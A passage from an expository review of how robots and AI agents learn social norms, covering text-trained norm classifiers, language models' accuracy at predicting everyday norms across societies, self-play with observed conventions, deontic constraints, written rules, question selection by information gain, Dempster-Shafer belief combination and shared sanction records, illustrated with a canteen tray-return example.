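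| Test sentences | Accuracy of always giving the more common label | Best classifier trained only on the comic | Best classifier after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | About 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | About 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

On *Plotto*, the classifier was no more accurate than a program that gave the same answer every time. Its answers still correlated with the right ones at 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, so it had learned something. The BERT version did best on *Plotto* but reached only 65.0% on science fiction, where a version based on a similar model, XLNet, did best. The XLNet version reached only 54.3% on *Plotto*. A designer with no labelled examples from the new setting would not know which version to choose.

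The labels also have a weakness. Frazier and colleagues asked the crowd workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which is closer to asking what people commonly do than what they approve of.

### The classifier as a second reward

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the comic-strip classifier to guide agents that learn by trial and error in three small text-based worlds. In the first, a player preparing for a game can help or annoy teammates. In the second, a superhero can stop a bank robbery peacefully or by a shorter, violent route. In the third, a post office clerk earns rewards for stamping forms and loses some of them by helping customers.

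For each action, the classifier receives a short description and produces two scores, N for normative and V for non-normative. The researchers compared three ways of using them:

1. reward = task reward × N
2. reward = task reward × (N − V)
3. preference for an action = the agent's own preference × (N − V)

The third method, called policy shaping, leaves the reward alone and re-ranks the available actions at every step.

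An ordinary agent learned to take the violent route in the bank robbery, while agents using either of the first two methods almost always took the peaceful one. In the post office, only policy shaping produced a clerk who regularly helped customers, but that clerk earned only about 40% of the highest task score. Judging by their formulas, the other two methods probably failed there because they multiply the task reward, so an action that earns no task reward gets no bonus for being normative.

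The classifier's judgements were weaker than these results suggest. Averaged over several wordings, it rated annoying teammates almost as normative as helping them: annoying them scored 0.345 for normative and 0.218 for non-normative, while helping them scored 0.363 and 0.200. Ignoring the team meeting scored slightly better than joining it. Al Nahian and colleagues report that the classifier was 83% and 85% accurate on unfamiliar stories without retraining, but the 2019 tables show accuracy that high only after retraining.

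The wording of the action descriptions also affected the agent's behavior. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action. With two of the three sets, a superhero agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions, but with the third it mixed peaceful and violent ones.

In the playground, agents using the first or third method chose "normative" actions about 40% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because an action counted as normative if the task did not require it and it did not cause failure, which, taken literally, includes annoying a teammate.

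### Language models and individual people

Modern language models have learned from far more text than one comic strip, and they can answer questions about norms without special training. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared them with individual Americans. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. In 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to predict each scenario's average rating.

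| Model | Average error, in points | Participants with a larger error | The same, with predictions rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models because participants gave their own opinions, so someone who knew the average American view perfectly but disagreed with it would have counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be.

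A follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this difference by having 320 people estimate the population's average for the same scenarios. Six language models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each act were simply right or wrong.

Some of the models' mistakes were large. Americans rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private activity that disturbs the service. People rated mumbling at the cinema 4.00 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 1.27, perhaps because "mumble" sounds negative even though a low voice is the most considerate way to talk during a film.

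Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49. By the formula used earlier for lunches eaten by the same diner, four such models provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and adding more models never raises that figure much above two. A designer who asks four models about trays and gets the same answer each time therefore has little more evidence than after the first. People's errors are less alike, so averaging improves their estimates much more. In the follow-up, combinations of people and models performed best.

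### Advice from a Danish radio programme

Ratings of short phrases capture little about conditions and exceptions. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, mention that people in Denmark generally avoid small talk on public transport, but that it is fine when the train is late. To test this kind of knowledge, they used *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme and podcast in which a panel, usually of three guests, discusses listeners' personal dilemmas.

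The researchers extracted 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes. They gave each one to several language models in Danish, followed by a question such as "What should I do?", with no hint that this was a test. Other language models then broke down both the answer and the panel's discussion into separate pieces of advice, each marked as recommended or discouraged, and matched those that proposed the same action under the same conditions. The final score is the average of two measures:

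stated agreement = matches with the same verdict / (model's pieces of advice + panel's pieces of advice)

explicit agreement = matches with the same verdict / all matches

Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open-weight model, scored highest at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) were too close to separate statistically. Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored lowest at 0.484.

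If each piece of advice matches at most one other, two identical answers score only 0.5 on stated agreement, because the denominator counts both lists. They score 1 on explicit agreement, so a perfect answer averages 0.75. A score of 0.568 therefore does not mean 57% agreement.

The first measure also penalises long answers. Suppose the panel and a model each give eight pieces of advice and four of them match. Stated agreement is then 4/16 = 0.25. If the model adds eight suggestions that the panel never discussed, the figure falls to 4/24 = 0.17, even though the additions don't contradict the panel. Kostiuk and colleagues observed that Mistral Small gave shorter and vaguer answers than the larger Mistral model, so its lead may partly reflect its style rather than better knowledge of Danish norms.

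The researchers acknowledge several other limits. The producers choose dilemmas that entertain, and guests on a public broadcast may keep controversial opinions to themselves. The researchers checked most steps of the process against human annotators, but they reviewed the transcription only briefly and did not test whether the final score agrees with human judgement. Gemma 3 also served as the matcher, which may have raised its own score. The programme is also a limited source for a canteen robot, because listeners write in about dilemmas and are unlikely to ask about routine norms such as returning a tray.

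### How much models know about other societies

The American results do not show whether models can estimate how norms differ between countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using ratings from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, made up of 15 behaviours in 10 situations each. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in every society.

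Within a given society, the models' estimates separated acceptable from unacceptable conduct quite well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey. The estimates were much less accurate for differences between societies. For a typical scenario, they varied between societies 43% to 49% as much as the survey's averages did. The correlation across societies was 0.23 to 0.33, so the estimates were often wrong about which societies were stricter.

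A short calculation shows how little the name of the country helped. Let c be the spread of a model's estimates relative to the true spread, and r their correlation with the truth across societies. If the model gets the worldwide average right, its squared error, relative to using that average for every society, is

1 + c² − 2rc

With each model's average c and r, this comes to about 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. For most of the models, estimates tailored to a society were hardly better than a single correct estimate for all 90. This is only a rough guide, because the models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly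 about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar. If so, text could help a canteen robot more with norms about couples kissing at the table than with norms about trays.

When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. But these default answers were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. When the 90 societies were ranked by how close their survey answers were to the models' default answers, the United States placed between 4th and 24th.

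Asking the models in the local language helped modestly. In 16 societies, it raised the correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and no model reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic.

Text also accumulates over decades, during which norms change. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models how 120 norms had changed in 26 societies since a survey from the start of the century. Always guessing "more permissive" would have been right for 56% of the norms that changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 65% right, but the other three models got 46% to 52%.

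The evidence for a specifically Western advantage is mixed. The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a separate study of moral values, rather than everyday etiquette, in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

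The survey is an imperfect benchmark because about 70% of respondents were students and the samples were not nationally representative. However, the results hardly changed when the researchers compared GPT-5's estimates for students with the students' own answers. Newer models may do better.

### What text repairs and what it distorts

Text is useful for several of the faults in demonstrations described earlier, but it has gaps of its own.

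| Fault in demonstrations | What text can add | What text tends to lack or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Too few rare situations | Accounts of situations that a robot might wait years to see | Situations peculiar to one building |
| Prohibitions leave little to observe | Explicit statements that something is forbidden | Rules so obvious that nobody writes them down |
| Violations and reactions are missing | Stories about offenders and what happened to them | How often people in this place actually react |
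| The recorded people are unrepresentative | Opinions from many places and groups | Countries and languages in which people publish little |
| People do things they disapprove of | What people say one should do | How much deviation they tolerate in practice |

Text has a sampling bias too, because the people who write about norms, like those filmed demonstrating them, are not a random sample. Kostiuk and colleagues note that US users dominate Reddit, where many researchers find everyday dilemmas. Frazier and colleagues point out that the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier also learned American norms. They suggest retraining it on stories from other cultures, but few such collections are labeled.

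The difference between stated and practised norms can be an advantage. In the earlier speeding example, a robot car would learn from text that drivers should respect the limit, but it may not learn how much speeding they tolerate. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar tendency in everyday norms. All four models rated conduct as less acceptable on average than the survey's respondents did, and their ratings within a society were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely. A robot that relied on these models would treat the canteen's norms as somewhat stricter, and more divided into right and wrong, than they are.

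A robot also cannot infer from a norm alone what happens when somebody breaks it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Right and Wrong* that earlier work mostly taught models what is acceptable, although social intelligence also requires anticipating who will enforce a norm and how.

The largest gap in text is local rules, such as what diners in a particular canteen do with their trays when the rack is full. If nobody has written a rule down, a language model has to infer it, and the tests with invented norms showed that this often fails.

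### When the text is confidently wrong

Suppose the company opens a canteen in another country, where staff clear the tables and nobody minds if diners leave their trays behind. The designer asks a language model whether diners there are expected to return their trays. The model answers yes with a probability of 0.999, based on texts from elsewhere. The robot uses this as its prior when it starts observing the diners.

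The table shows how many diners the robot has to watch, on average, before its belief in the norm falls to 0.05. As before, 90% of diners would return their trays under a norm, and either 40% or 80% would do so without one, depending on the column.

| Prior belief in the norm | If 40% return trays anyway | If 80% return trays anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 5 diners | About 70 diners |
| 0.99 | About 11 diners | About 175 diners |
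| 0.999 | About 14 diners | About 230 diners |

With the wrong prior, the robot has to watch only nine extra diners if the evidence is clear, which takes a few minutes, but about 160 if the evidence is weak. A wrong prior does the most damage for norms that the robot can rarely observe, which are also the norms for which a designer would most want help from text. If the question concerned a full rack, which one diner in 200 encounters, even nine extra cases would take about 1,800 visits.

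A correct prior reduces the number of observations a robot needs. In a canteen that has the norm, a robot that starts at 0.5 must observe about six diners to reach 0.95, while one that starts at 0.999 is already above that. With the 40% baseline, the confident prior therefore saves six observations when it is right and adds nine when it is wrong, so it reduces the average number only if the model is right in more than about 60% of such cases. That threshold is easy to meet for norms that hold nearly everywhere, but perhaps not for those that differ between countries.

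The designer can limit the damage by discounting the model's answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its texts say nothing useful about this canteen, in which case the prior should be 0.5. The combined prior is

0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

With the 40% baseline, the robot must observe about eight diners instead of 14 to discover that the norm is absent. If the norm does exist, the robot usually needs only one or two diners to reach 95% confidence. The 20% should come from checking the model's earlier answers against real communities, because the model's stated confidence does not measure how well its training texts describe this particular community.

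## Adding structure, questions and feedback to scarce demonstrations

To learn rules that nobody has written down, the robot has to learn more from the demonstrations it has or collect other evidence. The designer can add structure, meaning assumptions about what kind of norm could explain the behaviour. The robot can also ask people, or learn from a shared record of what others have objected to.

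| Remedy | Data fault it addresses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the community follows a stable convention | Too few observations | A simulation in which the community's convention is stable |
| Extract duties and permissions before practising | No demonstrations of what happens after a violation | Demonstrators who all comply |
| Compare good encounters with bad ones | Demonstrators who make mistakes | A score that separates good from bad |
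| Combine written rules with learned norms | Demonstrators who break serious rules | Correct written rules for the serious cases |
| Ask people | Cases that nobody demonstrated, and explanations that predict the same behaviour | Frank answers, and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one |
| Share a record of sanctions | Too few reactions in one learner's own record | Even-handed enforcement |

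### Choosing between stable conventions

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Either convention works if both follow it, and neither person gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such a pattern a Nash equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, use this property to learn a convention from very few observations.

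An agent can find an equilibrium without any demonstrations through self-play, which means practising in a simulation with other agents that are also learning. The drawback is that it may learn to keep left and then join a community that keeps right. Observationally augmented self-play therefore adds a small sample of the community's behaviour. Each simulated agent adjusts its policy π to maximise

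expected reward in the game + λ Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a, as in imitation learning, and λ sets its weight. The agent learns from the reward how to move around without collisions, while the recorded actions steer it towards the community's convention.

In the main test, ten simulated drivers moved around a grid with a limited view of their surroundings. They earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Lerer and Peysakhovich repeated ordinary self-play 20 times. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and a driver from one kind of group did badly in the other. With 20 observations, two for each driver, the augmented method reliably taught a new driver to keep to its group's side of the road. Imitation learning with the same 20 observations could not produce a competent driver.

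The observations were needed only to determine which of two conventions applied. Everything else, such as steering and avoiding collisions, came from 800,000 simulated episodes. The method therefore suits a robot that has few demonstrations but an accurate simulation of the task.

A second test had many more possible conventions. A speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, who only had to match three landmarks with three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, who also had to navigate to the landmark, but the augmented method succeeded with relatively few observations. In a third game, two players could gather plants alone or earn more by hunting a stag together. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting, because hunting alone earns nothing, but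 the augmented method often did when it had a moderate number of observations of hunters.

The method fails if the community's behaviour is not an equilibrium of the simulated game. Suppose returning a tray takes a diner 1 unit of effort, and one abandoned tray in five draws a frown. Returning trays is then stable only if diners would put in more than 5 units of effort to avoid a frown. If the designer leaves frowns out of the simulation, self-play teaches the robot to abandon its tray while the demonstrations teach it to return the tray, and the result depends on λ. A very large λ isn't a safe solution, because forcing agents to match the demonstrations can create false equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who each earn more when more of the others choose the same action as they do. If one of them always has to choose A, the other four can still settle on B.

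In all three games, an agent that knew the convention had no reason to break it. The same is true of keeping left in a corridor, but a person who knows the norm of returning a tray can still have a reason not to follow it. The other players were simulated agents, so the tests do not show how well the method works with people.

*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) extends the method to records of actions without the situations that led to them. For example, a French driver visiting England can see that people keep left without knowing what each driver was reacting to. A second network learns to distinguish the learner's actions from the recorded ones, and the learner adjusts its policy until they are hard to tell apart.

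Such a record can rule out many policies. With ten equally common situations and two possible actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If people take the first action in half of the situations, 252 policies fit the record. If they take it in nine out of ten, only ten fit. Tucker and colleagues report that, with as few as two full pairs of situation and action, the method came closer to the desired convention than earlier methods did. They also warn that an unrepresentative record pushes the learner towards the wrong convention. In the canteen, a robot that learned from a record of mostly lunches would return trays as often as lunch diners do, even if it worked in the evening.

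### Extracting duties before practising

A robot that learns by trial and error among people breaks norms while it practises, and its collisions, unlike those in a simulation, can hurt someone. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little measured such violations in a simulated supermarket with norms against shoplifting, blocking the exit and bumping into other shoppers. At the start of training, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations in one shopping trip.

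Their alternative is to extract simple constraints from demonstrations first and practise within them. For each state, the learner applies three rules:

1. If the demonstrators always took the same action, that action is obligatory.
2. If they took different actions, each of those actions is permitted.
3. Every other action is forbidden.

The learner then needs practice only where it has a choice. Scheutz and Little tested this with 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a shopping basket. Of the 349 positions where the learner might have needed to decide, 278 had a single obligatory action. The constrained learner completed the errand nearly every time from the start of training, while an unconstrained one took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. When every action had its intended effect, the constrained learner also committed no violations.

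Most of the 278 "obligations" are probably just steps on a good route to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action labelled obligatory may only be the best one, and that one labelled forbidden may only be slower. These labels do little harm on the same errand in the same shop, but they describe the shop's norms poorly.

The demonstrations were also unusually consistent, because they came from one artificial agent that had practised with explicit penalties for violations. Human shoppers would take more varied routes, so fewer positions would have a single obligatory action. People would also make mistakes. If one diner in 1,000 abandons a tray, abandoning trays counts as permissible for everyone under the second rule.

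A constrained learner also cannot recover if something pushes it into a state that no demonstrator visited, because the third rule forbids every action there. The robot that strays behind the counter has the same problem. The constraints also refer to particular positions, so they are of little use in a shop with a different layout.

To get around this, Scheutz and Little compare demonstrations at the places they have in common and look for facts that changed between one shared place and the next. From two shopping trips with different lists, their algorithm inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These duties don't depend on particular positions, so they could apply in another shop. But two trips are too few to separate norms from convenience. The algorithm made getting a basket a duty along with paying, which is compulsory, although a shopper who buys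 one lemon doesn't need a basket.

### Learning from encounters that go wrong

People's mistakes can be useful to a learner that can recognise them. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which a pedestrian and a driver both want to cross a junction first. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 participants. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained 50. In a collision, the driver ended with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

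Yang and colleagues sorted the encounters by the two players' combined score and by who crossed first, with collisions in a category of their own. By comparing the categories, they identified three principles of good coordination:

- **Outcome predictability.** It soon becomes clear who will go first. A neural network estimates the probability p of each outcome (pedestrian first, driver first or collision), and the researchers measure uncertainty by the entropy −Σ p log₂ p. Three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1.58 bits, while probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.57.
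- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other gives way. The researchers express how much a player favours the other as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In the best encounters, the two angles soon add up to about 90°. A lower sum means that both are racing, and a higher one that both are holding back.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first.

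The researchers then wrote these principles into the instructions of language models. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the team trained small, fast policies to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had people play against these policies. When the instructions included the three principles, the person and the policy together scored nearly four times as much as when the instructions only described the task, and 43% more than human pairs. The people themselves also scored more with this partner than with any other, averaging 68 points.

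The principles account for only part of the 43%. In another version, the model was instructed only to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing first. The version with principles scored 12% higher than this cautious version, which must therefore have scored about 28% higher than human pairs. Caution raised scores partly because a collision loses the two players 250 points in total, while a perfect crossing earns them 150. Preventing one collision in every 20 encounters can therefore raise the average score by up to 20 points. The version with principles still did better because, in tests on recorded encounters, the cautious models gave up the chance to cross first too often.

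Yang and colleagues also trained four imitators on the human encounters and had all the artificial players compete with one another. None of the imitators matched the version with principles. The imitator trained only on the best encounters did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, and the researchers suggest that it never learned to recover when coordination broke down. Removing every flawed demonstration from a dataset may therefore make the resulting robot worse.

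The experiments cover one crossing game and include no population with different norms. The first two principles might carry over, since they don't specify who should go first. The third could be harder to transfer. Participants' drivers tended to cross first even from equal starting positions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the pedestrian's larger penalty. In a town where drivers stop for anyone near the kerb, a car that learned this tendency would break the local norm.

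The method also depends on a score that separates good encounters from bad ones. The researchers had this score because they had designed the game. In a canteen, the designer would have to decide whether a good lunch is quick, is quiet or leaves the kitchen staff little to do, and each choice could lead to different principles.

### Written rules for serious matters

The movements of speeding drivers don't show whether speeding is as serious as running a red light. To deal with this, *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) has the designer write down mandatory norms, such as traffic law, while the agent learns the others from data. If the two conflict, the written rules take precedence.

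The agent has a reputation between 0 and 1 that depends on how well it complies. At each step, the system measures the distance d between the agent's action and the nearest acceptable one, and calculates

compliance = max(1 − d/τ, 0)

where τ is the largest deviation that still earns any credit. It does this for both groups of norms and uses the lower result. A violation immediately lowers the agent's reputation to that level, and good conduct gradually restores it. The system multiplies any positive reward for the task by the reputation, so an agent with a reputation of 0.26 receives 26 points instead of 100. Penalties grow as the reputation falls, up to double.

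The designer also chooses how quickly the agent recovers its reputation. In a small grid where a learned norm forbade walking on the lawn, an agent that needed four good steps to recover earned 86 points by cutting across the lawn and 67 by going around it. Going around became the best choice only when recovery took at least nine steps.

The main test was a simulated junction where the agent had to give way to a car with priority. The written rules covered priority, safe driving and a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the agent learned normal acceleration from simulated drivers.

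| Version | Time to cross, in steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers who supplied the data | 217–225 | Stop for the other car, sometimes speed |
| Written rules and learned norms | About 225 | Resembles these drivers within the speed limit |
| Written rules only | About 150 | Obeys the law but accelerates abruptly |
| Learned norms only | About 160 | Accelerates normally, sometimes speeds, and crosses without stopping |

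Varys and colleagues conclude from the last row that an agent with data alone cannot tell how serious a norm is. The drivers in the data stopped at the junction, but the agent could gain more by breaking this norm than it lost in reputation. The comparison is not quite even, however, because in the versions with written rules the simulator replaced any dangerous speed with the nearest safe one. Those agents, unlike the one with learned norms, could not have driven into the other car's path. The test therefore supports using a hard limit for serious norms, but it doesn't show that an agent could never learn from data how serious a norm is. Recordings that included other people's reactions might make this possible.

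In the canteen, the kitchen could write down that the robot must never enter the area with hot oil, and let it learn from demonstrations how close it may stand to people. This protects against demonstrators who break serious rules, but only if the kitchen remembered to write those rules down. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish antisocial from social behaviour if both are legal and occur in the data. If one recorded diner in ten leaves a tray behind and no written rule forbids it, the robot may treat this as normal.

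### Asking the question that separates the hypotheses

A question can settle some matters that observation cannot. In the earlier example, everyone used the canteen's left door, and the robot could not tell whether this was a habit, a convenience or a prohibition on using the right one. To choose a question, the robot can calculate how much it expects to learn from the answer:

information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer under each hypothesis

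The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the answer would be unpredictable even if the robot knew which hypothesis was true, for example because people would have to guess. The table shows the gain in bits if the three hypotheses are equally likely and people answer accurately.

| Question | Habit | Convenience | Prohibition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
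| Do people here usually use the left door? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| May people use the right door? | Yes | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Why do you use the left door? | "I always have" | "It's nearer the lifts" | "We have to" | 1.58 |

The third question appears to be the best, but people often cannot explain their own habits. If only 60% of them gave the true reason and the rest were equally likely to give either of the other two reasons, the gain would fall to 0.21 bits. The second question would then be much more informative, and its answer is all the robot needs to know before it opens the door.

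*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) applies this principle to robots that learn what a user wants. Robots that chose questions to maximise information gain asked ones that users could answer confidently, and in simulations they learned faster than robots using the established method of volume removal. The paper also derives a stopping rule, under which the robot asks a question only if its expected value exceeds the burden of asking it. In a canteen, that burden would include interrupting a cook at the busiest time of day.

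The robot in that work is learning the preferences of the person it questions, so that person's answers are authoritative. But a norm belongs to a community, and a single diner may be mistaken about it or belong to a subgroup with a different view. To learn a norm, the robot would have to ask several people, preferably from different social groups.

People also learn about the robot from its questions. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a robot that shows a person several possible movements and asks which is best. If it carries the dishes at a different height in each, the person will think it is unsure about height. This could help in the canteen, because a cook who hears the robot ask about the right door may also mention the delivery times. But if the robot asks only about doors, the cook may assume it already knows about trays.

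*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) tested a simpler approach on Pepper, a humanoid robot. At each of ten locations, Pepper asked three questions about what people may do there, which took about ten seconds in total. It chose which actions to ask about at random and never asked about some of them. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies, so the test shows that a robot can collect and store such answers, but not how well the approach would work with people who disagree. When an answer created a new norm, Pepper recorded it with 100% certainty, so one dishonest or mistaken passer-by could teach it a false norm.

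Asking is particularly useful for norms that apply to robots, such as whether the robot should queue with the diners. However, the robot can only calculate the gain of questions about hypotheses it already has. If none of its hypotheses include that the tray rack might fill up, it won't ask what to do when that happens.

### Weighing what people say

People's statements about norms can be ambiguous or insincere. Suppose a hospital visitor tells the robot, "You don't have to take your tray back." This rules out an obligation, but returning trays could still be optional or prohibited. A trainee who says "You must take it back" while a supervisor is listening may only be repeating official policy.

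Dempster–Shafer theory, which Sarathy and colleagues use for their intervals, can represent both problems. A learner can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them, and can leave some belief uncommitted if the speaker may be unreliable. If the robot considers the visitor 80% reliable, it assigns 0.8 to "optional or prohibited" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted.

A cleaner, whom the robot considers 90% reliable, then says "Don't touch the trays." Dempster's rule combines the two statements. It multiplies the beliefs for each pair of possibilities, one from each statement, and assigns the product to what the two have in common. "Prohibited" is compatible with both statements, so it receives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9, which resolves the ambiguity in the visitor's statement. "Optional or prohibited" receives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the remaining 0.02 is uncommitted.

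Now a second visitor, whom the robot considers 50% reliable, says that everyone must return their trays. This contradicts most of what the robot has heard, and 0.49 of the total belief falls on impossible combinations. Dempster's rule discards this share and scales up the rest, so the belief in a prohibition falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. This is reasonable if the second visitor is mistaken, but it would hide a real difference if two wards had different rules. The robot should therefore record the conflict, since a value as high as 0.49 is a reason to ask whether the speakers were talking about the same place.

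The robot should never treat a speaker as completely reliable, because Dempster's rule would then give no weight to anyone who disagreed with that person. It should also count each statement only once. Counting the first visitor's remark twice would raise the robot's belief that there is no obligation from 0.8 to 0.96 without any new evidence.

The reliability figures are the weak point of this method. A person can guess how frank people are in front of a supervisor by imagining the same situation, but a robot has no such experience. The designer therefore has to supply the figures or estimate them from cases where the truth later became known.

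### A shared record of sanctions

A robot that sees one usable sanction in 500 lunches would learn faster if it could also use the sanctions others have seen. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, studied groups of simulated agents with access to a public record of sanctions. They compare this record to a database of honking that self-driving cars could use to adapt to local driving habits.

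The record lists every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, what the first agent saw, and whether it punished the second. Each agent trains its own classifier to predict from the scene whether the group would disapprove. Unlike the early norm mining described above, this method also learns from occasions when an agent could have punished another but didn't. Agents receive a small reward for punishing conduct that their classifier predicts the group would punish, and a larger penalty for punishing anything else.

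In one of the two test environments, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of a given colour grow faster as that colour's share of the total rises, so everyone benefits if the group settles on a single colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more overall than groups without it. Both kinds of group used about as much punishment, but those with the classifier directed it more consistently at agents who planted other colours or ate without planting.

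Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved and the pattern persisted. A newcomer can therefore learn from a record of sanctions what a group enforces, even when every member would prefer a different norm.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using a second environment in which agents had to agree on which type of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves earned more than agents without a classifier, but less than those with the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose at first and then fell, possibly because once everybody complies, the classifiers have no more violations to learn from and forget what the group used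 to punish. The researchers avoided this by stopping the classifiers' training early, but an agent with a frozen classifier cannot learn a new norm if the group adopts one.

A shared record helps only a learner that uses it, and in the NormGym tests described earlier, the language models' beliefs improved less after other agents' violations than after their own. People also punish much less often than the simulated agents. Suppose ten people could react to each abandoned tray, and one person reacts to one tray in five. The record then contains one disapproval for every 50 opportunities. The classifier predicts disapproval only when the probability of disapproval is at least 50%, so it would predict that the group approves of abandoned trays. Comparing the reaction rates for abandoned and returned trays would work better. If returned trays draw a reaction in only one of 5,000 opportunities,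 abandoned trays are 100 times as likely to draw one.

Biased enforcement would cause a different error. Suppose trainees and managers abandon equally many trays, but onlookers object to 60% of the trainees' cases and only 10% of the managers'. A classifier with data on their clothing would learn that trainees must return their trays and managers need not. If robots then made up half of the onlookers and acted on this classifier every time, the recorded objection rates would become 80% for trainees and 5% for managers. Trainees would go from drawing 6 times as many objections as managers to drawing 16 times as many, so the record would give the next robot trained on it even stronger evidence for the double standard.

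Hiding people's clothing from the classifier would not solve this. Disapproval averages 35% in the original record, so the classifier would label abandoned trays acceptable for everyone. The record also cannot show whether the difference is unfair, because the canteen might exempt managers. The robot could ask the diners whether managers have to return their trays, preferably out of managers' hearing.
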